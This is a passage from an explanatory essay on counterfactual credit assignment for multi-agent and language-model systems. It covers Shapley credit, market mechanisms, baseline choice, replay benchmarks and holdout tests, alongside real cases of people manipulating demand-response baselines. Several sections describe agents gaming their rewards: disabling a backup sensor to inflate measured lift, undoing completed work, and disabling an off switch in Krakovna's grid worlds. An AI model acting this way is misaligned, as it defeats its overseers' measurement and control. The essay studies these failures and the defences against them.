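According to *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, no earlier method got all of this right. Rules based on time give more credit to later actions, so after a lucky win they reward the last action, which did nothing. Methods that learn to predict the reward from the whole sequence fail to separate skill from chance. Hindsight Credit Assignment fails because both branches end with the same observation. Other hindsight methods consider one action at a time, so they miss how it combines with later actions.

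COCOA's failure here is a little surprising. Its formula should give the last action on the luck branch a score of zero, since either action leaves the chance of reward at one half. The error may come from how COCOA estimates the score.

The usual comparison with the agent's average behaviour correctly gives zero to that last action, but it also gives zero to the first action on both branches. Giving the first action zero is reasonable, because the two branches are worth the same until the agent learns the right last action. Counterfactual Shapley credit for the first action also averages zero once failed attempts on the skill branch are included, because the first action gets $-0.125$ in those attempts. Li and colleagues prove that their credits push the policy in the same direction, on average, as the original rewards, so any advantage in learning must come from less noise.

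The experiments fit that explanation. With no noise in the rewards, several older methods matched or beat the new one. When random noise with a standard deviation of 3 was added to every reward, the new method succeeded most often and learned fastest among the methods that worked. It simulates each attempt twice, but needed at most a quarter as many attempts. In a second task, a chain of up to 25 correct choices with a tempting way out at every step, it was the only method that worked on long chains. But it needed a special way of choosing which past attempts to learn from and 16 simulated reruns for each attempt, so it didn't reduce the total amount of simulation.

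The method needs a simulator that can return to an earlier state, which rules out most work with real people or machines. It also assumes that the random events are independent. A hidden cause that affected several steps, such as a crowd approaching the corridor, would break that assumption. The credits also depend on the baseline policy. The tests so far use very small worlds.

### Shapley values for teams of language models

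A team of language models can be rerun with one agent left out, but the other agents then see a different conversation and write different things. The comparison therefore takes a lot of compute, and its result changes from run to run. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to get Shapley values from a single run.

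Their method starts with the points in the final answer that earn marks. A language model traces each point back through the conversation to the statements that support it and the agents that made them. The method then lists the smallest groups of agents whose statements would have been enough and divides the marks among them with the Shapley formula.

In one example, agent B supplies the key evidence, C rewords it, and E writes the answer from B's original. B and E can produce the answer without C, so they each get half the reward and C gets nothing. The attribution bonus would have rewarded C for taking part before a success.

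With three agents answering medical questions, the method used 85.7% fewer model calls than running every possible group, as one would expect from one run instead of seven. Its rankings agreed fairly well with those from the full calculation (rank correlation 0.814, where 1 is perfect agreement).

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the tracing depends on a model's judgement and that no single correct map of the conversation exists. A more serious limit for detecting capture is that one run can't show what another agent would have written. If A states a fact that B was about to state, the conversation contains only A's statement, so A gets the credit. Jiang and colleagues also found that some agents contributed little to the answer but did a lot of damage when they failed, so a low score doesn't mean the team can do without an agent.

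### The bucket brigade

The third alternative is a market inside the system, in which an agent pays for the situation it takes over. John Holland, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, designed an early version for programs made of many small rules. Each rule has a condition and an action, and posts a message that can trigger other rules. Holland's *Properties of the Bucket Brigade Algorithm* describes how such a program can identify which early rules deserve credit for a later success.

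Every rule has a strength, which works like money. When several rules could act, each bids a fraction of its strength, and the highest bidders win. A winner pays its bid to the rules whose messages triggered it. For example, if a winning rule has a strength of 80 and bids an eighth of it, the rules that triggered it share 10. When the environment pays a reward, all the rules active at that moment share it equally. A rule therefore survives only if it receives at least as much as it pays, and strength gradually passes back from the rules active at the reward to those whose earlier actions led to it.

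Each run of the sequence moves the money back by only one step, so the money takes about 20 runs to reach a rule that acts 20 steps before the reward. Holland's remedy is a general rule, such as one for "going home", that stays active throughout the plan and passes money straight from the end to the beginning.

Holland also considered capture, where one rule would "parasitize" another. The parasite sends the message that triggers its customer but doesn't do the work the customer needs. He argued that it would go broke, because the customer often can't act and so doesn't pay. But if a useful rule does the work at the same moment, the customer does act. The two suppliers then split the 10 equally, so the parasite gets 5 without doing the work. Holland called this case more interesting, in brackets, but didn't pursue it.

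### Hayek's rules on property and money

Baum and Durdanovic (2000), in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy*, think this kind of gap explains why systems like Holland's never learned to link many rules on hard problems. Because many rules are active at once, no rule clearly owns the reward. If four useful rules are active when a reward of 10 arrives, each gets 2.5. If a fifth rule is also active, each gets 2, even if the fifth does nothing or hinders the others. This is an attribution bonus with a window of one step. Holland's going-home rule collects a share in the same way, whether or not the plan needed it.

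Their own system, Hayek, is a collection of small programs, or modules, each with some wealth. Three principles are meant to prevent this kind of capture:

- Everything has an owner. At each step, the system auctions the whole world to one module, and only that module may act on it, collect its rewards and sell it.
- Every sale is voluntary. The current owner can keep the world by making the highest bid, which costs nothing because it pays itself.
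- Modules can't create money by trading with each other. Whatever one pays, another receives.

If all modules refuse unprofitable deals, a new module can earn money only by increasing what the world pays the system as a whole. Modules that make bad deals lose their wealth, and the system removes them. Baum and Durdanovic list Eurisko among the systems that lack property rights of this kind. That fits the story of the heuristic H59, which could add its name to a discovery without paying the heuristics that had made it.

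One sale in the corridor shows how this works. The owner of the corridor collects 1 if the lamp comes on. In the quiet corridor, a module that waits has a 0.10 chance of the lamp coming on, so it bids no more than 0.10. A module that presses the working switch has a 0.37 chance and spends 0.05 on the press, so it can afford to bid up to 0.32. If it bids 0.12, it wins, pays 0.12 to the previous owner, and makes an average profit of 0.20 (0.37 − 0.05 − 0.12). The table gives the highest bid each module can afford in three situations.

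| Situation | Waiting module | Pressing module |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet corridor, working switch | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| Busy corridor, working switch | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Dead switch, after footsteps | 0.95 | 0.90 |

The pressing module can win the bidding only in the quiet corridor, where a press is worth its cost. An attribution bonus would have paid it 0.95 for pressing the dead switch after footsteps. Under bidding, it would have to pay at least as much for the corridor as the light is likely to bring in. The price is higher when others or chance have already made success likely, so it acts as a counterfactual baseline that the bidders set themselves.

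The sale price is accurate only if the competing bidders are well informed. If only one module could hear footsteps, the others might bid no more than 0.67, the average chance of light in the original corridor. The module that could hear them might then buy the corridor for 0.68, do nothing and expect to receive 0.95. It would earn money for predicting the light without causing it. The previous owner also keeps the sale price, whether it prepared the corridor or was just lucky.

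Baum and Durdanovic tested Hayek on a puzzle that involves moving coloured blocks between stacks to copy a target stack. Hayek learned to solve almost all random puzzles with targets 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed at most 8. When they broke their own rules by letting modules create money, the system learned to exploit that instead of solving puzzles. When they broke them by letting money drain away too fast, the economy collapsed until its modules were essentially random.

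In another test, they chose the winner of each auction at random, with higher bids more likely to win, as some researchers had recommended for systems like Holland's. The system then never solved puzzles with more than six blocks, even with a built-in count of the blocks already in place. Choosing the winner at random takes away the owner's right to refuse a sale. If the owner bids 0.90 to keep a corridor and another module bids 0.10, the other module wins one time in ten and pays 0.10 for something worth 0.90, so capture becomes profitable again.

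These tests are good evidence that the rules matter in Hayek, but they don't show that a market would work as well elsewhere. Only one module can act at a time, which doesn't suit a lamp that needs two simultaneous presses. Motion sensors, safety filters and people also don't bid for the right to act. If a motion sensor lights the lamp without buying the corridor, the module that owns the corridor at that moment collects the reward. The auction can then prevent capture only if the bids already account for how often the sensor fires.

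## Which baseline to use, and whether the agent can shift it

### What "without the agent" means

To calculate lift, an owner has to decide what "without the agent" means. In the corridor, it means that the agent doesn't press. In general, a designer can remove the agent, have it do nothing, or substitute either its average action or one it took in the past. The table applies each choice to an agent that has pressed the working switch half the time. The removal case assumes that the agent's control box also powers the sensor.

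| What replaces the press | Credit for a press |
|---|---|
| The agent waits | 0.098 |
| The agent's average action | 0.049 |
| One of the agent's past actions, drawn at random | 0.098 or 0, averaging 0.049 |
| Nothing at all, since the agent and its control box are gone | 0.771 |

These differences don't matter for an agent learning what to do. Waiting also earns 0.672 under removal and loses 0.049 on average under the two middle rules, so pressing beats waiting by 0.098 in every row. The choice of baseline matters when the owner pays real money, compares several agents, or decides which ones to keep.

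Doing nothing is a poor default when the agent's job is to keep something going. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment means a crash. Measured against that default, a driver would earn credit every second for preventing a crash. Following the road would be a better default, but someone has to define a suitable default for each task.

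An average avoids this problem but needs a list of actions to average over, and steering angles are continuous, so they can't all be listed. In *Self-Evolving Default Action in Counterfactual Credit Assignment for Cooperative Continuous Control*, Huang (2027) trained teams of two to seven simulated cars to drive close together past oncoming obstacles. Each agent could choose any steering angle up to 45 degrees either way. Averaging over randomly chosen angles works badly because the critic has too little training data on unusual angles to predict their results. Huang's method instead uses a single angle drawn from the agent's own past.

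According to Huang, this method did better than COMA and several others, and one past action made a better baseline than the average of several. COMA was at a disadvantage because it needs a fixed list of manoeuvres, though Huang reports tracing the gain to the credit rule itself in further tests. The method ignores the current situation when it draws a past action, so a sharp turn made beside an obstacle can become the baseline on an empty stretch of road.

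In *Agents that Matter*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of baseline can change the results for teams of language models. Their teams had four or five specialists, and some also had an orchestrator, an agent that assigns the work and writes the final answer. The tasks covered planning, office work, research and programming. They calculated each agent's Shapley value twice, once for removing the agent and once for keeping its role but running it on a different model.

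Removing the orchestrator lowered the success rate by 16 to 34 percentage points in every team that had one. Replacing its model changed the rate by −4 to +3 points. So the orchestrator was either one of the most important members or almost irrelevant, depending on the comparison. Removal measures how badly the team breaks down without someone in that role, while replacement measures how much depends on the model that fills it. The two agreed on some agents, such as the only agent in the programming teams that could write code, where both removal and replacement did harm.

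Lu and colleagues also tried a shortcut. Instead of removing an agent, they had a language model predict how the team would do without it. On the planning tasks, the predictions were wrong in 30% to 52% of cases, and most of the errors were too optimistic. An owner who relied on them would set the baseline too high and reward useful agents too little.

The sensible baseline is the alternative the owner is considering. Lu and colleagues tested this by improving one agent's instructions in each team. The teams' average success rate was 48.0% when they chose the agent by the measured effect of better instructions, and 44.2% when they chose it by the effect of removing it. They didn't test doing nothing, average actions or past actions as baselines.

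### A second controller that reacts

The corridor's sensor fires with the same probability whatever the agent does. Suppose the owner replaces it with a backup sensor, which checks the lamp one step after the agent's turn and turns it on if it is still off. Suppose also that the switch now works every time. When the agent presses it, the lamp comes on and the sensor does not fire.

Without the press, the sensor would have detected that the lamp was off and lit it. If the comparison includes this reaction, the agent's lift is 0. If the sensor's action is instead fixed at what it actually did, which was nothing, the corridor stays dark without the press and the agent's lift is 1.

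If the owner paid the agent on the second basis, capture would return, even though the rule was meant to prevent it. Pressing would earn 1, or 0.95 after the cost, although it would only light the lamp one step sooner. Waiting would earn 0, because the sensor would then fire and the lamp would be on in both the real case and the comparison. The baseline is 0 after a press and 1 after a wait, so it depends on the agent's action and violates the independence condition. The remedy is to hold the sensor's rule ("light the lamp if it is off") fixed and let the sensor's action change.

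COMA holds teammates' actions fixed only within the current step, and its critic's prediction of later reward accounts for how they will react afterwards.

### Pre-emption and actual causation

A lift of 0 is the right answer for deciding whether to press next time, but it is an odd answer to who lit the lamp. The agent lit it, and the sensor never fired. Philosophers call this pre-emption, where one cause produces the outcome before a backup can. In the standard example, two children throw stones at a bottle. The first stone shatters it, and the second flies through the space where the bottle was. The first stone broke the bottle, even though the second would have broken it otherwise. Pre-emption differs from overdetermination because only one of the two potential causes produces the outcome.

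The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of actual causation, which concerns what caused a particular event and not what tends to cause events of that kind. They describe a situation with variables and equations. Let $P$ be 1 if the agent presses, $F$ be 1 if the backup sensor fires, and $L$ be 1 if the lamp is lit. Then

$$F = 1 - P, \qquad L = \max(P, F).$$

In Halpern's 2015 version, an event is a cause if it has no unnecessary parts and changing it would have changed the outcome while some set of other variables kept their actual values. The set can be empty, which gives the ordinary test of whether the outcome would have happened anyway. It can also contain $F$, which was actually 0. With $F$ held at 0, changing $P$ from 1 to 0 changes $L$ from 1 to 0, so the press caused the light. If the switch is dead, the sensor fires whether or not the agent presses.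 No choice of set then makes the light depend on the press, so the press is not a cause.

An owner could pay for actual causation instead of lift. In the original corridor, the owner would pay for every press that turned on the lamp, an average of 0.30 per press. That falls between the lift of 0.098 and the attribution bonus of 0.771. Pressing a dead switch would earn nothing, even after footsteps. But, as with the Shapley value, the agent might press even when a press costs more than the lift. The agent would also have no reason to prefer the quiet corridor to the busy one, since a press would earn 0.30 in both.

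The answer also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose a press lights the original lamp and the sensor then fires when the lamp is already on. If the model has a variable for whether the sensor turned on the lamp, that variable is 0, and holding it at 0 makes the press a cause. If the model has a variable only for whether the sensor fired, the lamp would have been lit without the press, so the press on its own doesn't count as a cause. Two auditors with the same log could reach different results without either making a mistake.

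For training an agent, lift computed with the sensor able to react is a better measure than actual causation. Actual causation is closer to how people assign thanks or blame, though, and a contractor who lit the lamp could fairly object to being paid nothing because a backup existed.

### Letting later agents respond

Deshmukh, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *COSAC*, built this kind of lift into a training method for teams whose members act in a fixed order, each seeing what the earlier ones did. If $a_1, \dots, a_k$ are the actions of the first $k$ agents and $R$ is the team's reward, the credit for agent $k$ is

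$$A_k = \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_k] - \mathbb{E}[R \mid a_1,\dots,a_{k-1}].$$

Agent $k$'s credit is the expected reward just after it acts minus the expected reward just before. Earlier actions stay fixed because they have already happened, while later agents respond to whatever agent $k$ does. With the backup sensor, the expected reward is 1 both before and after the press, so the press gets no credit.

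To estimate these expectations, COSAC runs the team many times and fits a simple model in which each action adds a fixed amount to the reward. It then queries the later agents for what they would do after the real action and after alternatives, without carrying out or scoring those actions. Finally, it uses the fitted model to predict the reward in each case.

The credit splits into a direct effect and an effect through later agents. Suppose the model adds 1 for a press and 1 if the sensor fires, and the agent presses half the time. The direct effect of a press is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. The sensor never fires after a press but fires half the time overall, so the effect through the sensor is $0 - 0.5 = -0.5$, which cancels the direct effect.

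Deshmukh and colleagues tested COSAC on artificial problems where they could calculate the exact credit. With 16 agents, its average squared error was about one-thirtieth that of a method that gives every agent the same credit. More accurate credit did not always improve learning. The shared-credit method learned slightly better in teams of two, but in teams of ten, COSAC's gap to the best possible reward was 18% smaller.

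They also tried leaving out the effect through later agents. When later agents reacted only weakly to earlier ones, the shortened version did as well as the full one or slightly better. As later agents reacted more strongly, the full version did better than the shortened one. Allowing for reactions therefore seems worthwhile only when the reactions are substantial.

Fixed amounts per action can't describe a reward that depends on a combination of actions, such as two agents making matching choices. COSAC did worse than the shared-credit method in a game of this kind until Deshmukh and colleagues added a term for each pair of actions. The number of these terms grows quickly with team size.

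The results for language models are weaker. In a four-agent programming team, COSAC reduced the average shortfall from a perfect score during training by 61%, but one of ten tasks accounted for 81% of the improvement. Both methods reached the same final score in 22 of 30 runs. The method also assumes that each agent acts once and that the designer can query later agents about what they would do. The designer could do this with a motion sensor that follows a known rule, but usually not with a person.

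### Disabling the sensor

So far, the agent has treated the second controller as fixed. But an agent rewarded for lift can increase its reward by making the alternative worse. For example, in the original corridor, which has a working switch and a random sensor, the agent might be able to disable the sensor before pressing the switch.

With the sensor disabled, the lamp comes on with probability 0.30 after a press and never otherwise. The measured lift rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and the agent's net reward per press from about 0.05 to 0.25, but the chance of light falls from 0.77 to 0.30. An owner who looked only at lift would conclude that the agent had become three times as useful.

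The measurement is accurate for a corridor with no sensor, where a press does add 0.30. But the corridor has no sensor because of the agent. Compared with a corridor where the original sensor still works, the agent's contribution is $0.30 - 0.672$, or about $-0.37$.

### Baselines from work on side effects

Researchers who try to stop agents from doing unnecessary damage have studied the same problem. Krakovna and colleagues subtract a penalty from the agent's ordinary reward at each step:

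$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1}; s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $d$ measures how far the actual state is from a baseline state $s'$, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The paper compares three baselines. The starting state is the world as it was when the agent began. Inaction from the start is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. Stepwise inaction is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action.

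An owner could use the same baselines to calculate lift. The table shows what the agent would earn, before the cost of a press.

| Baseline | Wait | Press | Disable the sensor, then press |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, with the lamp dark | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| Inaction from the start | 0 | 0.10 | −0.37 |
| Stepwise inaction, applied only to the press | 0 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Stepwise inaction, applied to every action | 0 | 0.10 | −0.37 |

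The agent benefits from sabotage only in the third row, where the owner checks what the press added but not what disabling the sensor took away. In the last row, disabling the sensor loses 0.67 and the press then gains 0.30, for a total of −0.37, the same as inaction from the start.

A starting-state baseline doesn't reward sabotage, but it gives the agent credit for everything the sensor does. When designers use it for a penalty, they also penalize the agent for changes it didn't cause, so the agent may try to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world of a sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a customer. The agent could reach its goal just as fast without touching the dish. With a starting-state baseline and a penalty for making other states harder to reach, it learned to take the dish off the belt so that the customer couldn't eat it.

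A baseline of inaction from the start avoids that mistake but can lead the agent to undo its own work. In another grid world, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline at every later step. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off, collected its reward, and put the vase back on the belt to break. In the corridor, a repeated penalty could lead the agent to turn the lamp off after being rewarded for lighting it, but a single reward at the end of the window would not.

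Stepwise inaction stopped this behaviour in the vase test because it evaluates each action only once, but it can miss delayed effects. Just after the agent disables the sensor, the lamp is dark, as it would have been anyway, so a comparison at that moment shows no harm. Krakovna and colleagues therefore run the situations with and without the action forward, with the agent idle in both, and compare what follows.

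The comparison has to look far enough ahead. Suppose the owner looks only one window ahead when judging the sabotage, but the sensor stays broken permanently. The agent loses 0.67 once, then earns 0.30 instead of 0.10 for each window in which it presses. By the fourth such window, it is better off than if it had left the sensor alone.

Even a suitable baseline can fail if the penalty counts the wrong kind of change. In a further test, an off switch would end the attempt before the agent reached its goal, unless the agent disabled it. With inaction from the start as the baseline, penalties that counted only lost options let the agent disable the switch, since doing so gave it more options. Penalties that counted any change in its options prevented this. Krakovna and colleagues used an exact model of each tiny test world to work out what inaction would lead to, but few owners have such a model.

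### Electricity customers who shifted their baselines

People have manipulated baselines for money in demand response schemes, which pay electricity customers to use less power than usual when demand is high. The baseline is the customer's normal use. A higher baseline makes the reduction look larger, so customers gain by raising it, whereas the lamp's agent gains by lowering the chance of light.

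*Order Assessing Civil Penalty* (2013), from the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), describes how Lincoln Paper and Tissue, a mill in Maine, did this. The mill generated some of its own electricity and bought the rest from the grid. New England's grid operator set a new customer's baseline from its purchases on five business days. On those days in July 2007, Lincoln cut back one of its generators during the scheme's hours, which raised its purchases from about 16 to 19 megawatts. This cost the mill about $10,000.

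Lincoln then went back to running the generator normally and offered to reduce its purchases on almost every working day, usually at the lowest price allowed. The operator nearly always accepted. Under the operator's rules, days with an accepted offer didn't count towards updating the baseline, so the inflated figure fell slowly, from 19.4 megawatts at the end of July to 17.7 the following February. Over about six months, Lincoln received $379,016 for returning to its usual routine, around 38 times what inflating the baseline had cost it.

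FERC found that Lincoln had neither used less electricity nor generated more to earn the money. It ordered Lincoln to repay the full amount with interest and pay a $5 million penalty. Lincoln had chosen an immediate decision by the commission over a hearing before an administrative judge.

Another Maine mill, Rumford Paper, faced similar accusations. FERC staff alleged that a consulting firm, Competitive Energy Services, had advised Rumford to inflate its baseline and then freeze it with daily offers. According to *FERC Orders Civil Penalties and Disgorgement for Manipulation*, a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, Rumford settled in March 2013 without admitting or denying the allegations. It agreed to pay a $10 million penalty and give up about $2.8 million in profits. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Issues Three Civil Penalties Regarding Manipulation of ISO-NE's Demand Response Program* (2013)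 reports that FERC later fined the consulting firm $7.5 million and its managing member, Richard Silkman, $1.25 million.

An agent can shift a baseline more quickly if it is measured just before each event. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013) concerns Enerwise, a company that managed demand response for the owner of the Camden Yards baseball park in Baltimore. One permitted method compared a customer's electricity use during an emergency with its use in the hours around it. Stadium staff testified that Enerwise had told them to turn on everything they could beforehand. On 24 September 2010, just after the grid operator announced an emergency starting in two hours, witnesses saw the stadium lights come on, although there was no home game.

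The operator noticed the extra use and refused to apply that method to the stadium's three emergencies in 2010. Under another method, the stadium had still reduced its use as promised, so it had only tried to make the reduction look larger. Enerwise agreed to pay a $780,000 penalty in a settlement that also covered unreliable generators. Enerwise accepted the facts but neither admitted nor denied breaking the rules.

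These cases show that people will pay to shift a baseline when the rules make it profitable. They come from enforcement files, so they don't show how common the practice is.

### Protecting the baseline

The simplest protection is to fix the baseline in advance. If the corridor's owner always subtracts 0.672, disabling the sensor only costs the agent money. But the Lincoln mill inflated its baseline on the days used to set it. An agent in the corridor could likewise unplug the sensor while the owner was measuring the baseline and plug it back in afterwards. The owner would then subtract 0 and pay the agent an average of 0.67 for doing nothing. The measurement should therefore cover a period before the agent knew about the payment or could influence the result.

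A fixed baseline also goes out of date. If the sensor wears out and fires half as often, a press earns −0.09 before its cost and a wait earns −0.26. Pressing still earns more than waiting by the true lift, so a program in training would learn the right action, but a contractor would quit because both actions lose money. Updating the baseline fixes this but lets the agent influence it again. In the New England scheme, the grid operator proposed raising the minimum price for offers so that it would accept fewer of them and customers' baselines would update more often.

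The owner could also keep the baseline out of the agent's reach, either by locking the sensor's cabinet, much as Lenat protected part of Eurisko's code, or by using similar corridors that the agent never enters to estimate the chance of light. Locking the cabinet is cheap and prevents the sabotage itself, but it works only against methods the owner has thought of. Other corridors make a good comparison only if they are as busy as the agent's.

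Random assignment removes that difference by choosing at random where the agent acts, but how well it works depends on what the owner randomizes. If a coin flip before each press determines whether the agent may go ahead, the agent can no longer save its presses for moments when it hears footsteps. The comparison also lets a backup sensor react as it normally would. But it doesn't detect sabotage, because the disabled sensor is missing whether or not the agent presses, so the measured lift is still 0.30.

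To catch sabotage, the owner has to randomly assign whole corridors to the agent or to a holdout group before the agent can change anything. The agent's corridors would then be lit 30% of the time and the holdout corridors 67% of the time, which reveals the loss of 0.37. The agent must also have no access to the holdout corridors, or it could disable their sensors too and bring back the apparent gain of 0.30.

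## How accurately the counterfactual can be measured

In the corridor example, the owner can calculate that the lamp would have come on 67.2% of the time without a press, because the sensor's firing rate is given. Real owners have to estimate this figure, and there are three main ways to do it.

| Method | What it needs | What it costs | How it errs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | A simulator that can return to a saved moment | Extra simulation for each agent or action | Noise when luck matters more than the action, and any faults in the simulator |
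| Learned critic | Records of past attempts | Little beyond training the critic | Wrong values for actions the records don't cover |
| Randomised holdout | The power to withhold the action in randomly chosen cases | Whatever good the action would have done in those cases | Noise in small samples, and only an average over many cases |

### Replay with the same random events

Suppose a simulator runs the corridor once with a press and once without. If each run draws its own sensor firings, the lamp may come on in one run and not the other by chance. If both runs use the same firings, the results differ only when the press changes the outcome, which happens about one time in ten. Both methods give the right lift on average, but sharing the firings makes the variance about 4.5 times smaller. Statisticians call sharing the firings in this way common random numbers.

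The replay method in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* removes only some of the luck from the comparison, because it makes fresh random draws once a run departs from the recording.

### The FLARE wildfire experiment

Moghaddasi (2026), in *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark*, built a simulator called FLARE to test credit directly. A fire spreads at random across a 64-by-64 grid, and eight agents try to contain it: four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft. At each step, every agent picks one of 20 actions, each of which pairs a move with either a firefighting method or no firefighting. The agents can get in each other's way; for example, an aircraft can't drop water right beside a ground crew. The simulator can save its state at any moment, including the state of its random number generator, and rerun from there with a different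 action and the same random events.

Moghaddasi trained teams on four kinds of feedback:

- **Shared reward.** Every agent receives the team's reward, which falls as more of the map burns.
- **Replayed difference reward.** The simulator reruns each step without the agent's firefighting, and the agent earns the burning that it prevented in that step.
- **Local reward.** The agent earns a fixed amount for every cell it treats in or next to the fire.
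- **Learned credit.** A critic like COMA's estimates how much better the agent's action was than its average action.

The local reward resembles an attribution bonus in that it rewards two agents for treating the same cell and rewards treatment that saves nothing. The replayed difference reward gives no credit in either case.

Moghaddasi trained eight teams on each kind of feedback, using the same eight random seeds for each kind, and tested every team on the same 30 new fires. The burn score is the time each cell spent burning, capped and averaged over the map, so lower is better. These scores are averages of the middle four of the eight teams.

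| Feedback | Burn score |
|---|---|
| Replayed difference reward | 20.9% |
| Local reward | 24.7% |
| Shared reward | 26.6% |
| Learned credit | 27.0% |

The replayed difference reward beat every other reward on every seed. The local reward also beat the shared reward on every seed, so even crude individual feedback helped. This is probably because treating cells near a fire usually does some good.

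The original rules let ground crews wet cells without carrying water, which could have favoured the difference reward. Moghaddasi therefore retrained the teams with limited water and more places where crews could start a firebreak. Teams trained on the difference reward then scored 11.3%, compared with 17.5% for the local reward and 21.2% for the shared reward.

Learned credit did no better than the shared reward, although it also gave each agent its own feedback. In four of the eight runs, the policy had stopped changing by the end because its action scores had exceeded a fixed limit. Removing the limit didn't help. Teams trained without it scored 27.3%, against 26.6% for shared-reward teams retrained alongside them. Showing the critic replays of some actions the agents hadn't taken brought the score only to 26.9%.

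### Why a critic can predict well and still give the wrong credit

Moghaddasi then checked the critics from the four runs that hadn't frozen. For each critic, the simulator returned to eight saved moments and played each agent's 20 possible actions through to the end of the fire, 16 times each. That makes about 20,000 replays per critic.

The four critics predicted the team's return well, with an R-squared between 0.91 and 0.95, where 1 would be perfect. But the credit they gave to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large. When Moghaddasi used 64 replays per action at earlier moments in the fires, the factor rose to between 20 and 42, because noise inflates the replayed credit and extra replays remove some of that noise. Giving every action zero credit would have been more accurate than using any of the critics.

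In 19 to 47 of each critic's 64 cases, none of the agent's 20 actions changed the outcome in any of the 16 replays, yet the critic still assigned credit. An owner who based bonuses on that credit would sometimes pay an agent that couldn't have affected the fire.

One cause is that credit is a small difference between large predictions. For one critic, the typical error in predicting the return was 0.0117, while the typical credit measured by replay was 0.00014, about 80 times smaller. Some of the prediction error is the same for all of an agent's actions and cancels when the critic compares them. This reduced the typical error in credit to 0.0013, which is still nine times the credit. R-squared barely reflects errors this small, and on these figures it would be only about 0.00001 lower for a critic that completely ignored the agent's choice.

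The other cause is that the critic has no data on what the untaken actions would have led to. Suppose its records contain many presses of the working switch and no instances of waiting. It can learn that the lamp comes on after 77.1% of presses, but its estimate for waiting is a guess. An estimate of 67.2% gives the correct lift of about 10 points, while an estimate of 30% gives a lift of 47 points, and the records fit both equally well.

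Moghaddasi proves the general version. If the critic raises its prediction by $\lambda$ for an action that the agent had probability $p$ of taking but didn't take, the credit for the action it took falls by $p\lambda$. The critic's fit to its records doesn't change.

A neural network fills such gaps by generalising from similar situations. Eight agents with 20 actions each can combine them in 25.6 billion ways, but each training run had only about 375,000 steps, so nearly all combinations were never tried. The critics also ranked the 20 actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft, which have quite different abilities. Untrained critics did the same, so training doesn't seem to have taught them what each type of agent is good at.

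### What FLARE leaves open

Oversized credit alone does not explain why learned credit trained poor teams, because the learning algorithm rescales credit before using it. A critic that made every credit exactly ten times too large would do no harm. The order in which the critic ranks an agent's actions matters much more, and replay could not establish the correct order. With 16 replays per action, the noise was about as large as the credit, and two halves of the same set of replays hardly agreed. For one critic, Moghaddasi ran 256 replays per action and still did not reach the precision set in advance. The near-identical rankings suggest that the critics may have ranked the actions badly, but the replays do not prove it.

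The reward used in training also counted only effects within one step. An agent that clears a firebreak well ahead of the fire gets no reward for it at the time, even if the break stops the fire ten steps later. This may have encouraged teams to attack the flames directly, as ground crews did on the one fire Moghaddasi chose in advance to examine closely.

The results come from one simulated task, one learning algorithm and one family of critics. Replay is also more accurate in FLARE than it would be in a real forest, because FLARE's agents work inside the same simulator that runs the replay. A simulator of a real forest would add its own errors to every replay.

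### The holdout calculation

Most owners can't rerun the world, but many can withhold the agent's action in some cases and see what happens. Suppose the agent wants to press the working switch in 2,000 cases, and the owner lets it do so in a random half of them. On average, the lamp comes on in 77.1% of cases with a press and 67.2% without. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.771\times0.229}{1000}+\frac{0.672\times0.328}{1000}}\approx 0.020.$$

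A typical result is therefore a lift of about 10 points with a standard error of 2, which is clearly above zero. With 100 cases in each half, the standard error is 6.3 points. The range within two standard errors of 10 is about −3 to 23, so the owner can't tell the working switch from one that does nothing.

The owner needs more cases to measure a smaller lift. In the quiet corridor, where a press adds 27 points, the lift equals two standard errors with 18 cases in each half. In the busy corridor, where a press adds 3 points, reaching two standard errors takes about 690 cases in each half. The attribution bonus leads the agent to the busy corridor, where the lift is harder to measure.

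A holdout also gives only an average, so it can show that presses add 10 points but not which of last night's presses mattered. *Amazon Ads Multi-Touch Attribution* (2025) describes randomised tests as too noisy and too coarse to assign credit to each ad a shopper saw. Amazon therefore combines them with a learned model, whose estimates are more precise but may be biased.

False claims of credit don't affect a holdout. *Media Measurement and the Assisted Own Goal* (2026) points out that a holdout compares total sales in the two groups, so it doesn't matter where a sale was recorded. Cookie stuffing redirects commissions without adding sales, so a holdout would show no increase in sales from it.

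### eBay's search advertising

*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports some of the best-known holdouts in advertising, a series of large field experiments on the ads that eBay bought on search engines. The second controller is a shopper who would have come to eBay anyway, often by clicking the unpaid link just below the ad.

The problem is most obvious when someone searches for "eBay". In 2012, eBay stopped buying ads for such searches on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engine, but kept buying them on Google for comparison. About 99.5% of the lost clicks came back through unpaid links. This test wasn't randomised, but such a complete replacement is hard to explain any other way. Blake and colleagues found no measurable short-term benefit from these ads.

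For other searches, such as those for a type of product, eBay switched off its Google ads in about 30% of US regional markets for around two months. Sales hardly changed. The estimated return on the ads was −63%, a loss of 63 cents on every dollar, though the margin of error was wide. An ordinary statistical comparison of spending and sales, with controls for place and time, had produced an estimate above 1,600%. That estimate was too high because people click on search ads when they already want to buy.

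eBay's ads brought in new and infrequent customers. But most of the money was spent on frequent customers, who bought as much without the ads, so the average return was negative. This is like paying mostly for presses in the busy corridor in the lamp example. The results may not apply to a less famous company, because fewer people would look for its unpaid links.

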